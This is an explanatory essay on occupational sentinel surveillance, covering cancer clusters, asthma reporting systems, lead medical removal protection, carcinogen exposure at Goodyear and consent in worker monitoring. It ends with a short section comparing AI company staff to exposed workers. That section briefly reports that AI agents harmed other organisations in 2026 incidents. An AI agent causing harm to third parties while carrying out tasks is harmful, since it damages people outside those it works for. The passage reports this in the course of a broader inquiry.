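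Japan requires employers to report when more than one worker at the same workplace develops the same type of cancer within a year. Watanabe and colleagues tested this threshold on a hypothetical workplace with 300 men of working age, where they expected 0.19 cases of bowel cancer and 0.01 cases of gallbladder or bile duct cancer a year. They conclude that two cases of the same cancer in a year indicate a raised risk at most workplaces.

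That conclusion is too strong. The paper's own figures imply that about 4% of such workplaces would have two cases of the same type of cancer each year by chance, or around 40 false alarms a year among 1,000 workplaces. Bowel cancer alone would account for two fifths of these. The rule still gives a sensible reason to start asking questions, particularly if the cancer is rare.

### Why real harm goes unnoticed

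Latency hides many cases because workers fall ill after they have left the job. *Neglected Occupational Risk Factors* notes that a cancer caused by asbestos can take more than 30 years to appear. Most occupational cancers therefore appear after retirement, when the patient's doctor may know little about the old job. The Osaka patients fell ill unusually young, which made their cases much easier to connect.

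The healthy worker effect, which keeps most seriously ill people out of a workforce, can also hide harm. Suppose a workforce would normally have 75% of the general population's death rate. An exposure that raised its deaths by a third would make the two rates equal, so comparing them would show no excess. Comparing workers with other workers avoids most of this problem, which is one reason NIOSH compared telephone operators with other telephone operators.

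The same selection continues after people are hired. Healthy workers tend to stay longer than sick ones and so build up longer exposures (Stayner, Collins and colleagues, 2017). If a solvent gives some people asthma within two years and they leave, the workers with ten years of exposure will be those who tolerate it, and long exposure will look harmless. An English statistician described this bias in 1885, but practical ways of correcting for it are recent.

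Losing track of workers who leave usually hides harm. Kumagai and colleagues could not trace 14 of their 62 men and assumed they were alive, so the true death rate may have been even higher. Losing track of workers can also create a false alarm. Women who have a baby may stop working, while those who miscarry often stay, so a survey of current staff would overstate the miscarriage rate. This is why the Dallas investigators tried to trace women who had left.

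Small workplaces make all of this harder. More than 99% of Japanese workplaces have fewer than 300 employees, and many have nobody whose job is to notice illness. The Japan Times' *Sanyo-CYP suspected of violating industrial safety and health law* (2013) reports that Sanyo-CYP, an Osaka company, admitted it had not appointed the industrial physician or safety supervisor the law required. Stayner and colleagues write that automation has left too few workers in some jobs for researchers to study even common exposures such as welding fumes and lead.

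Diseases with many causes are the hardest to trace to work. In the 300-man workplace, the expected number of lung cancers over ten years is 1.13. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, an investigator would have to wait for four cases. If a substance doubled the risk, only 19% of such workplaces would reach four cases, and the investigator would miss the hazard in the rest. A tenfold increase in gallbladder and bile duct cancer would be easier to notice, even though it would cause slightly less illness than a doubling of lung cancer.

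### What a clean record shows

When a workforce has no cases, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the risk that could still be present. If the true rate is *r* per person-year and investigators have observed *n* person-years, the chance that they see no cases is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. They can therefore exclude rates above 3/*n* at 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

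If 300 workers are observed for ten years (3,000 person-years) and none develops the disease, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per 1,000 a year. At that rate, about 4% of workers would develop the disease over a 40-year career, and the same exposure among a million members of the public would cause about 1,000 cases a year. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to 1 per 100,000 a year would take 300,000 person-years without a case, far more than most workforces can provide.

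None of the women in the Osaka printing section developed bile duct cancer, but this is weak evidence that something protected them. They contributed only about 247 person-years, so the rule of three allows a rate of up to 12 per 1,000 a year. The men's rate was 14 per 1,000, and the women's average exposure was less than half of the men's.

The calculation also assumes that the disease has had time to appear. The shortest latency among the first eleven Osaka patients was seven years. A study that followed 3,000 printers in the same conditions for their first six years would probably have found no cases caused by the solvent in 18,000 person-years. The rule of three would then have put the risk below 1 in 6,000 a year, about a seventieth of the rate among the Osaka workers.

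## Can a workforce be watched on purpose before anyone is ill?

Health officials can watch a workforce on purpose, but nearly all their methods require them to know beforehand what to look for. Three designs are common, and two of them can start before anyone is ill. Doctors can examine a group of exposed workers at regular intervals, and officials can keep records of dangerous exposures, which is called *hazard surveillance*. In the third design, selected doctors report certain diseases to a health authority, which then inspects the workplaces concerned. This reporting starts with a patient and mainly helps the patient's coworkers.

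### Doctors who report chosen diseases

By the 1980s many US states required doctors to report occupational disease, but the laws achieved little. *Sentinel event notification system for occupational risks* (Baker, 1988) gives several reasons. Many states asked for reports of every occupational disease without listing the diseases. Doctors had no agreed criteria for diagnosis, and no particular doctors were responsible for reporting. Most states had little or no money or staff to act on a report.

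NIOSH designed SENSOR to correct these faults and began funding it in ten states in 1987. Each state was to recruit doctors, clinics and laboratories as "sentinel providers", who would report cases to a surveillance centre, usually in the state health department. The centre would confirm each case, look for the same illness in co-workers, examine the workplace and tell the employer how to reduce the hazard.

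NIOSH wanted to track conditions that usually come from work, are fairly common, are easy to diagnose, appear soon after exposure and may be reversible. Its first six were carpal tunnel syndrome, lead poisoning, hearing loss from noise, asthma, pesticide poisoning and silicosis. Most failed at least one criterion. Silicosis, for instance, usually takes years to appear and is incurable. The criteria make sense for a system meant to protect co-workers in time, but they exclude most cancers.

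### From one case of asthma to a factory visit

Six of the ten states tracked asthma, according to CDC's *Occupational Disease Surveillance*. The best account of the results is Reilly, Rosenman and colleagues' *Surveillance for Occupational Asthma*, which covers Michigan and New Jersey from 1988 to 1992.

Suppose a car worker develops asthma after spraying paint that contains isocyanates, the chemicals that caused the most cases in both states. The worker's doctor reports the case, and health department staff interview the patient about the job and the symptoms. They count it as occupational asthma if a doctor has diagnosed asthma, the symptoms are linked to work, and the patient was exposed to a known cause. Measurements showing that the patient's lung function worsens with exposure can substitute for a known cause, so the system can accept a case caused by something new. New Jersey lent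 some patients portable meters to take these measurements themselves.

Inspectors then visit the plant, where they may interview co-workers, sample the air and check ventilation and respirators. Michigan's inspectors worked for the state's workplace safety agency and could cite the employer for violations. New Jersey's inspectors worked for the health department and sent written recommendations to the employer, the union, the patient and the doctor.

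The two states finished reviewing 768 reports. Of these, 328 met the full definition, 207 were possible or related cases, and 233 lacked evidence of asthma or of a link to work. Michigan inspected 160 workplaces and interviewed co-workers at 105 of them. At 72 of those, inspectors found a total of 681 co-workers with symptoms that could be asthma, compared with the 381 patients the state had counted in the five years. Symptoms reported in an interview are not a diagnosis, but following up single cases still led inspectors to many more people who might have asthma.

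Inspectors took air samples at 109 Michigan workplaces and found levels below the legal limit at 93 of them. But Reilly and colleagues explain that regulators had set limits for substances such as isocyanates to prevent irritation and other toxic effects, and these limits are often too high to stop workers becoming allergic. Routine sampling also tends to miss the short peaks that follow a spill.

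SENSOR also found some new causes, including rose hips, which Michigan researchers described in 1990 as a new occupational allergen. But staff could not identify the cause in 109 of the 535 cases, so other new causes may have gone unrecognised.

New Jersey's inspectors returned to 14 workplaces and found that ten had tried to reduce exposure, even though the first air samples had been within the limits. Five of the six employers advised to install new ventilation had not done so, probably because of the cost. Employers often moved the sick worker to another job, which helps that worker but exposes the replacement to the same hazard.

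### How many cases did SENSOR miss?

SENSOR probably missed most cases of work-related asthma in Michigan. The state's hospitals discharged about 11,000 asthma patients a year without recording any link to work. If work had contributed to one in twenty of these, there would have been 550 such discharges a year, but SENSOR counted 76 cases a year. The true share may be higher, since Reilly and colleagues cite estimates that work causes more than 15% of asthma in adults. Pechter (2007), in *Massachusetts SENSOR (Sentinel Event Notification System for Occupational Risk) work-related asthma*, likewise describes the cases found in Massachusetts over 14 years as probably a small fraction of the total.

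A legal duty to report did not solve the problem. New Jersey made reporting compulsory in May 1990. The number of cases rose to 44 in 1991 but fell to 22 in 1992, the same as in 1988. *Global reporting and underreporting of occupational diseases* notes that doctors may have neither the training nor the time to investigate a patient's workplace.

A typical doctor's reports cannot give a rate of disease, because nobody knows how many workers they cover. The Netherlands deals with this by using a smaller group of occupational physicians who look after known numbers of workers. *Beroepsziekten in cijfers 2026* (2026), from the Dutch centre for occupational diseases (NCvB), lists 160 physicians in this group at the end of 2025. Their reports can be used to estimate how common each disease is in the main sectors of the economy.

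Sentinel reporting can also be much faster than official recognition. In a Spanish comparison of work-related asthma, patients identified by a sentinel system had been exposed for an average of 22 months, compared with 94 months for those whose asthma was formally recognized as an occupational disease.

Searching the electronic records that hospitals and clinics now keep might find cases that doctors do not report. In their 2017 review, Harrison and Muzaffar, of California's health department, asked whether the old SHE(O) list could guide such a search. Two occupational physicians translated the list's codes into ICD-10, the newer version of the disease classification, then went through all of ICD-10 for conditions to add. Harrison and Muzaffar concluded that the updated list "may still provide a useful rubric". That is reasonable for the codes, but the review did not test how many cases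 a search would find.

### European alerts for diseases that are not on a list

SENSOR asked doctors to report diseases that officials had already chosen. Several European systems instead ask doctors to report anything that looks like a new link between work and illness, even without proof. *Methods to recognize work-related cancer*, which describes Norway's experience, recommends a short form that records only the patient, the employer, the suspected exposure and the doctor's opinion.

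For *Early warning systems to detect new and emerging risks in Europe*, Palmen (2016) sent a questionnaire to 51 countries, and 23 replied. Seven had systems designed to detect new risks from chemicals, and ten had systems, mostly for compensation claims, that could be used for this. Palmen credits early warning systems with identifying several diseases, including silicosis in people who sandblasted jeans. That seems too generous in the case of silicosis, because doctors in Turkey first described it in jeans workers, and Turkey replied to the questionnaire that it had no such system.

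France has the most elaborate system. Doctors refer patients to occupational disease clinics in teaching hospitals, which enter each case in a shared database called RNV3P. In *Interview Eva Ougier Coordinator of the RNV3PE team*, ANSES, the French agency that runs the network, gives a total of more than 500,000 consultations since 2001. An expert group looks for signals in unusual cases, the scientific literature and statistical searches of the database. A signal can be a new pairing of a disease with an exposure, or a known pairing in a new kind of work. Alerts about a signal can go first to doctors in the network, then to its partners, who look for similar cases elsewhere, and finally to the authorities.

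The statistical searches use methods developed to find side effects of medicines. Bonneterre, Faisandier and colleagues (2010), in *Programmed health surveillance and detection of emerging diseases in occupational health*, illustrate them with systemic sclerosis, a disease that hardens the skin, and identify new exposures and trades to investigate. The methods look for exposures and diseases that occur together more often than expected. Suppose that 5,000 of 500,000 consultations involve a certain solvent and 200 involve a certain disease. If the two are unrelated, about two consultations should involve both.

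If a database is expected to contain two patients with a particular disease and exposure but contains ten, the pair is five times as common as expected, and the probability of ten or more by chance is about 1 in 21,000. But a search of 500 diseases and 500 exposures covers 250,000 pairs. If each pair had an expected count of two, about 12 would reach ten or more by chance alone. The patients are also in the database because somebody already suspected that their work had made them ill. A statistical signal is therefore only a reason to read the case files.

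*Sentinel and alert system (detection of new WRDs)* (Bonneterre and Vanrullen, 2017) describes a French signal that shows the system working well. A new process for making industrial furnaces burn more cleanly used a highly toxic metal compound that passes easily through skin. Factories normally use this compound at a few parts per million, but here workers handled up to 30 kilograms of it undiluted. The first worker had severe headaches and left the job. The second had liver damage and temporary changes in kidney function after maintenance work, and the worker's urine contained more of the metal after maintenance than before. The doctors concluded that the protection was inadequate and recommended stronger prevention.

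Two patients would normally be weak evidence, particularly with a complaint as common as headache. But the urine samples showed that the compound was getting into the worker's body during a specific task, so nobody had to wait for a cluster of cases.

SIGNAAL, the Dutch and Belgian system, is much smaller. A doctor reports a suspected case online, and specialists search the literature, assess the case and send the doctor their opinion. *Vroegsignalering van potentiële nieuwe beroepsziekten met het SIGNAAL meldingssysteem* (Noteboom, Coenen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of a new version, which received nine signals. The researchers classed lung complaints in a worker exposed to plastic grinding dust as a probable new occupational disease. They classed psittacosis, an infection people usually catch from birds, as a possible one in a waste worker and advised further research. Users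 liked the new version, but nine signals are too few to show whether it finds new diseases sooner.

RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, says that doctors in the Netherlands seldom detect new work-related health effects, or detect them too late. It blames poor communication between ordinary health care and company health services, and a financing system that gives insurers no reason to look for the cause of an illness. *Methodologies to identify work-related diseases*, a review by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, adds that alert systems often lack exposure measurements, cover some groups of workers poorly and are only weakly linked to prevention.

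### Examining the same workers over time

Medical follow-up can begin before workers feel ill or doctors suspect their jobs. Organisers list everyone who will be exposed and ideally examine them before the exposure starts. They repeat the same tests at intervals and compare each worker's results with earlier ones and with those of similar unexposed people. If several workers change in the same way, the organisers investigate the workplace. They also need to keep tracing people who leave.

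Follow-up is especially useful because it can find harm that causes no symptoms, such as the low sperm counts at Lathrop. Another approach is biomonitoring, which measures a substance or its breakdown products in blood or urine. A high blood lead level shows that a worker is absorbing too much lead, and the employer can reduce the exposure before the worker is poisoned.

However, someone has to choose the tests. The liver tests at Louisville and the FSH test at Lathrop were both unreliable, even though the doctors knew which organ to examine. With a new substance, doctors may not even know which organ to test.

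Adding more tests creates more false alarms. Suppose three of 300 workers have early damage, and a test detects 80% of such damage but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. It will flag two of the three and about 15 healthy workers, who will need further examinations and may be frightened needlessly. If doctors run 20 unrelated tests with the same error rate, about 64% of healthy workers will have at least one abnormal result. Comparing average results in exposed and unexposed groups helps, but when the groups are small, this comparison can miss a harm that affects only a few people. Workers may also refuse a test if their employer could see the result.

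### Recording exposures instead of illness

Hazard surveillance tracks workers' exposures and uses no medical tests. Officials choose a dangerous substance or practice, collect reports or measurements from workplaces, look for high or rising exposure, and require or recommend changes. They then check whether exposure has fallen. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, dangerous exposures are much more frequent than the diseases they cause, so trends are easier to see. Officials also don't have to wait out a disease's latency period or get access to medical records.

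In 1979, Finland began requiring employers to report their use of 50 carcinogens. In the first seven years, more than two thirds of the exposed workers worked with chromates, nickel and its inorganic compounds, or asbestos. Officials also checked why some reports stopped. In 38% of these cases the exposure had ended, more than half the time because the employer had switched to something that does not cause cancer. In 20% the exposure continued but the employer had not reported it.

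Records that inspectors collect for other reasons can be useful too. Researchers analysed OSHA's measurements of lead in workplace air from 1979 to 1985 and identified 52 industries in which more than a third of inspections found levels above the legal limit. These included smelters and battery factories, as expected, but many of the high readings came from small painting operations in businesses that nobody thought of as lead workplaces. Few people were looking for lead there, although the danger of lead paint was well known.

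Monitoring workers before anyone is ill generally works only if someone has already shown that the exposure causes harm. It can give false reassurance when the exposure limit is wrong or covers only one route into the body, as happened with DBCP at Lathrop.

Researchers are trying to extend hazard surveillance to substances with unknown effects. Stop Carcinogens at Work's *Risk-First Approach* describes methods that combine data on a chemical's properties with data on its use, ideally while the chemical is still new to the market. At a conference in September 2025, Nicole Palmen and Jolinde Kettelarij presented a preliminary survey of these methods, which appears in Modernet's *Uncovering Hidden Risks* (2025). They found that many assess only specific scenarios and may not detect a broad range of new risks. Such predictions could help doctors decide which workers to examine and which organs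 to test, but they depend on the chemical resembling something researchers already understand.

### Scientists who spliced genes

Two new technologies led people to ask whether to monitor the workers who used them before any related disease was known. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory staff and spread to the public. If so, the staff would probably fall ill first.

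The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976 that relied mainly on containment. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some required bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Health monitoring was a secondary precaution. A later version left each institution to decide whether a project needed monitoring, and suggested keeping records of the organisms people handled, investigating relevant illnesses, and taking blood serum samples at intervals.

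Choosing a test was difficult because any harm would depend on which gene a scientist had inserted and where the organism went in the body. Storing serum was a sensible way to postpone the choice. If staff later developed an unexplained illness, a laboratory could compare the levels of antibodies to the suspected organism in their old and new samples. This would not work if the harm left no trace in serum, and it would be of little use if nobody noticed the illness.

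No disease caused by recombinant DNA was found among the staff, and the NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years. It based that decision mostly on experiments, including evidence that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium survives poorly in the human gut. The health of the staff was encouraging, but the rule of three cannot give an upper limit on the risk without a count of exposed people or person-years. Monitoring was left to each institution, and there seems to have been no national count.

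### Nanomaterial workers

Engineered nanomaterials are manufactured substances with at least one dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres. They can behave differently from larger pieces of the same material, and their larger surface area relative to weight can make them more active in the body. Yokel and MacPhail (2011), in *Engineered nanomaterials*, noted a lack of documented human poisonings, but also very little research that could have found any. The main reason for concern was that ultrafine particles of similar size, such as those from welding and engine exhaust, can inflame the lungs and worsen asthma.

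The first obstacle was deciding who had been exposed to what. Manufacturers had produced more than 50,000 varieties of carbon nanotube alone, some of which contained leftover metal from production. When researchers tested nanomaterials, they often found different properties from those the supplier had stated. Two workers with the same job title might therefore have had quite different exposures. A study begun in 2008 to see whether researchers could follow carbon nanotube workers found that most manufacturers were small companies with no health and safety specialist.

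In 2009 NIOSH concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend any specific medical test for workers exposed to nanomaterials. It recommended hazard surveillance and ordinary precautions, and its researchers discussed *exposure registries*, which are lists of exposed people with details of their materials, tasks and dates. A registry has roughly the same purpose as stored serum had in recombinant DNA work, which is to let researchers start following people now and decide later which diseases to study. It also preserves a record of person-years, which nobody can reconstruct reliably decades later.

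In 2014, France began EpiNano, a voluntary registry of workers who handle engineered nanomaterials. In the United States, NIOSH researchers examined 108 workers who handled carbon nanotubes or nanofibres at 12 sites. Those with higher exposures had higher levels of some markers of inflammation and related changes in their blood and sputum. These changes may be harmless or early signs of disease, and only longer follow-up can settle which. Even with longer follow-up, a study of 108 people could detect only fairly common harms.

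The public also came into contact with nanomaterials soon after workers did. Yokel and MacPhail counted more than 1,000 consumer products containing them in 2011, with three or four new ones appearing each week. Workers may still breathe in much more from a loose powder than customers do from a finished product, so their exposure remains a useful guide.

### The 2025 framework

*A human sentinel surveillance framework for comprehensive exposure assessment* (Aktas, Chbihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single online platform that would combine parts of all three designs. Occupational health professionals would join as sentinel reporters and train for a particular project. They would then give workers a standard questionnaire, collect blood, urine or other samples, and enter the results under coded identities. Laboratories would measure substances in the samples, and researchers would compare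 exposure with health and look for unusual trends. The project team would update the tests as new concerns arose.

Using the same methods everywhere improves on existing alert systems, which often have a diagnosis but no measurement of exposure. If several countries collected comparable data, researchers could also combine results from workforces that are too small to be informative on their own. The framework helps much less with unknown hazards. Each project starts by choosing which exposures and health effects to measure, so organisers will tend to find what they expected.

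Two projects are using the platform. One is a network for measuring workers' exposure to chemicals in Africa. The other is a pilot in Flanders, Belgium, which plans to collect samples and questionnaires from 400 workers exposed to toluene, a common solvent. Hilde De Raeve and colleagues presented the pilot at the 2025 Modernet conference as a test of feasibility and usability.

Aktas and colleagues call the platform "validated" and write of its "demonstrated ability to reduce data latency", but they report no results supporting either claim and no hazard discovered with it. The platform also cannot yet send automatic notifications, which seems a serious gap in an early-warning system. The Flemish pilot can test whether busy doctors will use the platform and collect good samples, but not whether it would detect an unknown hazard, because toluene's main effects have been known for decades.

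## What is owed to workers whose illness serves as a warning?

Anyone who learns from a worker's illness owes that worker, above all, prompt control of the exposure that caused it. A monitoring programme can run for years without providing this, because every new case improves the evidence, the employer can cite the tests as a sign of care, and regulators can always ask for more data. Such a programme treats workers as test subjects and detects illness instead of preventing it.

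### Urine tests at Niagara Falls

Goodyear's plant in Niagara Falls, New York, uses ortho-toluidine, which causes bladder cancer, to make tyres pliable. According to Central Florida Public Media's *Why the government fails to limit many dangerous chemicals in the workplace* (2022), the company has measured the chemical in the air since 1976, and government scientists were testing workers' urine by 1990. One of those workers, Gary Casten, had five times as much of it in his urine after a shift as before. He stayed at the plant until about 2004, was diagnosed with bladder cancer in 2020 and died the next year. In May 2021, another worker's level still rose almost fivefold during a shift. That year, the number of bladder cancers among the plant's workers reached 78.

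Goodyear points out that air levels have fallen steeply and are far below the legal limit, and that it provides protective equipment and free cancer screening. The reductions matter, and because bladder cancer can take decades to appear, many of the 78 cases probably come from older, heavier exposure.

But the legal limit is 5,000 ppb, and it is based on research from the 1940s and 1950s that did not cover cancer. In 2021 NIOSH scientists estimated that even 10 ppb would cause between 12 and 68 extra bladder cancers per 1,000 workers. The plant's average in 2019 was 11.3 ppb. OSHA tries to keep the risk below 1 in 1,000, which would require a limit about 3,000 times lower than the present one.

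OSHA has not lowered the limit, largely because of court rulings. Since 1980 the agency has had to show that an existing limit leaves workers at "significant risk" before tightening it. In 1989 it tried to set or lower limits for 428 chemicals at once, and an appeals court threw them all out. In the 25 years to 2022, it updated only three chemical limits. David Michaels, who ran the agency under President Obama, had written a book chapter about the Goodyear cancers but decided that other chemicals were more urgent.

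### When monitoring is defensible

If people are going to work with a substance anyway, monitoring them is better than waiting for them to notice that something is wrong. Refusing to monitor the Goodyear workers would not have spared them the exposure. The men at Lathrop handled DBCP without medical checks, and early sperm counts could have shortened their exposure by years.

That is a good reply to the objection only when a finding leads someone to control the exposure. The vinyl chloride deaths led to a much stricter exposure limit within fifteen months. At Niagara Falls, tests showed for three decades that workers were absorbing a carcinogen, but no result required anyone to stop the exposure. An employer can avoid this by deciding in advance which result will lead to which action, who must take it and how soon.

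The reply also fails if monitoring becomes the reason for allowing an exposure the employer could have prevented. In the 1970s the lead industry proposed that regulators rely mainly on tests of workers' blood instead of a stricter limit on lead in the air. OSHA (1978) refused, partly because lead can build up in the body for years before the level in the blood becomes excessive. It wrote that workers "should not be expected to wait for protection" until that happened.

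OSHA set a limit of 50 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air and kept blood tests as a fallback. It estimated that about 32,800 of 97,500 heavily exposed workers had blood lead above 60 micrograms per 100 grams of blood, and that full compliance with the new limit would reduce that number to about 500. The blood tests were for those 500 or so, and for workers in plants that would need years to clean up their air.

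### Medical removal protection

This fallback, called *medical removal protection*, temporarily moves a worker away from lead without loss of pay when tests or a doctor's opinion show that further exposure would be dangerous. OSHA's *Medical Surveillance Guidelines* set out the procedure.

Suppose a woman in a battery factory has a blood lead level of 63 micrograms per 100 grams, and a second test within two weeks gives 61. Her employer must take her off any work where the air averages 30 micrograms of lead per cubic metre or more. She has a blood test every month and returns to her old job after two consecutive results of 40 or less. In the meantime, the employer must maintain her earnings, seniority and other benefits for up to 18 months.

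A worker whose results average 50 or more over six months also qualifies, unless the latest result is 40 or less. Anyone a doctor judges to be at increased risk because of a medical condition qualifies too, regardless of their blood test results. A worker can get a second opinion from a doctor of their choice, and if the two doctors cannot agree, those two doctors pick a third.

Protected pay is essential because a doctor depends on what the worker is willing to reveal. Early lead poisoning can cause subtle symptoms that nobody else can see, and without protection, a worker who mentions them may end up in a worse-paid job or with no job. Workers, medical experts and industry representatives all told OSHA that fear of this kept people away from examinations or made them withhold information. A programme for coal miners with black lung disease had guaranteed a transfer and some pay protection,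 but money worries still reduced participation.

OSHA considered making the tests compulsory but concluded that this would not make workers answer honestly. Workers could also take chelating drugs, which draw lead out of the body, to lower their reading on the day of the test. OSHA also rejected leaving removal to the worker's choice, because without protected pay, people who needed to leave would too often stay for the money.

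The rule also gives employers a financial reason to control lead, because those who let levels rise have to pay more workers to stay away from the exposure. Industry challenged the lead standard in court, and AIHA's *Getting the Lead Out* (2016) recounts that the appeals court upheld it in 1980, including medical removal protection.

The main weakness of medical removal for lead is that its thresholds are high. OSHA accepted in 1978 that lead could do harm at 40 micrograms, but a worker who stays at 45 for years may never qualify on blood tests alone. OSHA began seeking comments in June 2022 on how to update the standard (OSHA, 2022), and its list of rulemaking on medical removal shows no later step.

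Lead also suits this approach unusually well, because a blood test measures it easily and the early damage is reversible. Removing someone from exposure to ortho-toluidine after a bladder tumour appears is too late to prevent the tumour. With a new substance, there may be no test and no threshold. An employer could still promise to protect the pay of anyone a doctor advises to stop the work, which would make workers more willing to report symptoms nobody has yet linked to the job.

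### Surveillance or research?

A blood lead test is meant to benefit the worker who takes it. Storing a laboratory worker's serum in case somebody falls ill years later, as the NIH suggested for gene-splicing work, mainly benefits people in the future. Testing for lead is surveillance, while storing serum is closer to research, and workers are entitled to know which they are agreeing to.

Under the lead standard, workers can refuse to be tested, though an employer may make protected pay conditional on taking part in surveillance. The employer must tell the doctor not to pass on findings unrelated to lead. Workers receive a written opinion that includes their blood lead level and whether they are at risk.

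Workers who take part in research accept inconvenience or discomfort for the sake of others, so their consent has to be fuller. The US Department of Energy's guidance on worker studies, *In Conclusion*, calls on researchers to explain the purpose early, obtain fully informed consent, report interim and final results promptly, and respect a worker's freedom to refuse or withdraw. Confidentiality should also be stricter. An employer may need to know that a particular worker has to be moved away from lead, but doesn't need anyone's individual result from a study of a group.

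*The epidemiologic basis for the notification of subjects of cohort studies* argues that people have a right to know their own study results even if nothing can be done about the risk. That seems right, because someone who cannot reduce a risk may still want to leave the job, plan for illness or claim compensation.

A sentinel programme is both surveillance and research, since it is meant to help the workers and warn everyone else. Problems arise when the organisers do not make both purposes clear. From 1980 to 1984, NIOSH offered free bladder screening to former workers at a chemical plant in Augusta, Georgia. They had worked with beta-naphthylamine, a dye ingredient that causes bladder cancer. The screening was meant to find treatable disease and to supply data. *Long-Term Impact of Worker Notification* (Needleman and Connally, 2003) reports that most of the workers, who were largely Black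 men on low incomes, thought it was a lasting support programme. When the money ran out and the screening stopped, they wondered whether it had ever been for their benefit. Several mentioned the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated.

### Telling people years afterwards

Former workers are harder to reach than current ones, but they may be the most likely to fall ill. The Drake Chemical plant in Lock Haven, Pennsylvania, and its predecessor employed between 20 and 50 people at a time. The site made BNA until the state banned it in 1962, and may have produced some as a contaminant until the plant closed in 1981. In 1986 a registry began tracing everyone who had worked there.

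*Drake Chemical Workers' Health Registry Study* (Marsh, Leviton and colleagues, 1991) identified 408 former workers, 366 of whom were thought to be alive. A committee of former employees helped write and test letters that explained the risk, described bladder cancer as easily treated if doctors find it early, and offered free screening. After 40 months the registry had sent letters to 334 people, and 262 had enrolled.

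Three of the men had died of bladder or other urinary cancer, when only about 0.1 such deaths were expected, and another three were living with bladder cancer. Screening gave abnormal results for 27 people, and 18 of them completed a full examination, which included viewing the inside of the bladder with a scope. Doctors found no invasive tumours, but two people had abnormal cells that might have become cancer. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the screening saved lives. The known cases had appeared an average of 19 years after hiring. Most of those enrolled had not yet reached that point, and Marsh and colleagues expected six to ten more cancers over the next 20 years.

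Leviton, Chen and colleagues (1993) report in *Evaluation Issues in the Drake Chemical Workers Notification and Health Registry Study* that after five years, 81% of the people the registry could reach had enrolled, and 90% of those had returned at least once. They give much of the credit to the screening coordinator, who learned the names of the men's wives, drove patients to hospital and stayed with them all day. But she could not persuade most of the smokers to hear advice on quitting, although smoking adds to the risk of bladder cancer.

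In Augusta the contact ended after four years. Needleman and Connally interviewed 70 of the men more than a decade later. Almost all (96%) were glad someone had told them, and 93% knew they needed further tests even after a negative one. Yet 43% had not had a test in the previous five years. Half of those who explained why said nobody had notified them to go. Cost was rarely the reason. Men who received a yearly invitation under a legal settlement with the company were the most likely to be tested.

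All 70 had taken part in the original screening, so they may have viewed it more favourably than the rest. Even so, the interviews are good evidence that a single letter is not enough. They also show what the letters had left out. About a third of the men believed bladder cancer was contagious or were unsure whether it was, and some couples were afraid to have sex. Only a quarter knew that doctors could treat the disease effectively.

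The lasting problem is money. Drake had gone bankrupt, so public agencies paid for the registry, and Marsh and colleagues left open who should pay for a lifetime of screening. An employer that begins monitoring workers for a slow disease should set money aside at the start, since the company may not exist when the workers need the money.

### Do the results lead anywhere?

Even when a programme tests current workers regularly, the results may not reach everyone who could use them. *Communication aspects of feedback from workers' health surveillance due to hand-arm vibration* (Nordander, Hagberg and colleagues, 2025) found 30 studies of how to report results. All 30 covered feedback to workers, but only 14 also covered feedback to employers. None examined what happens when a worker receives a false result. The European Union requires health surveillance for many exposures but has not specified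 how to give this feedback.

These studies concern methods of communication, so they do not show what share of workers or employers receive results. *Company Representatives' Experiences of Occupational Health Surveillance for Workers Exposed to Hand-Intensive Work* (Eliasson, Dahlgren and colleagues, 2021) cites reports from Sweden that surveillance seldom leads to improvements in the workplace. One reason is that companies often send workers for health checks without first assessing their exposure, so the doctor can treat the patient but can say little about the job. When ten companies assessed exposure first, their representatives said it revealed risks they had not known about. These companies were willing to take part, while the other 20 of the 30 invited declined or did not reply.

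Employers can act on group results without knowing who is ill. A report that a quarter of the people on one production line have numb hands is enough to justify changing the line. In a team of four, though, the same report would probably identify the person, so the doctor may need to combine results from several teams or ask the person's permission before sharing it.

### Volunteers for sterility

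In 1977, when OSHA was preparing its strict limit on DBCP, the US National Peach Council suggested that informed workers could agree to bear the harm. In a letter that Bingham and Monforton reprint, the Council argued that sterility was not necessarily bad, since many people pay for it. It said workers who wanted no more children could volunteer for the jobs instead of having a vasectomy or their tubes tied, or to get around religious bans on birth control. Around 1960, Charles Hine, the toxicologist who had tested DBCP for Shell, had already reportedly joked at a party that he had found a male birth control drug.

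The Council was right that sterility harms some people much more than others, and that adults may choose it. But DBCP would be an unreliable contraceptive, because no one could predict which men it would sterilise, or for how long, and nobody had shown that it would sterilise women. The letter also treated sterility as the main danger, although DBCP had damaged the kidneys of rats and caused cancer in animals, and those risks matter even to a man who wants no more children.

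The offer was also less voluntary than it sounds. A worker who needs the wages may say he wants no more children, and one who does want children loses the chance of a job. OSHA rejected similar reasoning about lead, where some people wanted to keep women of childbearing age out of the industry. It found that lead could harm the fertility of both sexes and concluded that employers should make the work safe for everyone. The same answer applies to DBCP, because growers were asking workers to accept a harm that employers could prevent.

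Once an employer has done what is feasible to reduce a risk, a volunteer can validly accept what remains, provided the volunteer understands it and can refuse or leave without being punished. James Briggs, a union official who spent 20 years at the Goodyear plant, says new employees there now hear about the cancer risk during orientation. They are better off than Casten, who testified that nobody had warned him and that he would not have taken the job if someone had. But warning them does not excuse the company from reducing the risk further.

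Consent is harder when the hazard is unknown. Workers can agree to handle a substance whose effects are uncertain, and to give blood samples so that others may learn, but they cannot consent to a disease that nobody has thought of. If the employer later finds signs of such a disease, the earlier agreement no longer covers the risk. The employer has to tell the workers what it found and let them decide again whether to continue, with their pay protected if they stop.

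## Are AI company staff the first people exposed to the hazards of AI agents?

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions over many steps, such as searching files, writing software and running it. Staff at the companies that develop agents get new models before the public does and use agents far more than customers do. In that respect they resemble the men who made PVC at Louisville or packed DBCP at Lathrop. But in the worst incidents of 2026 the agents harmed other organisations, and there is very little evidence about how working with agents affects staff.

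### How much earlier?

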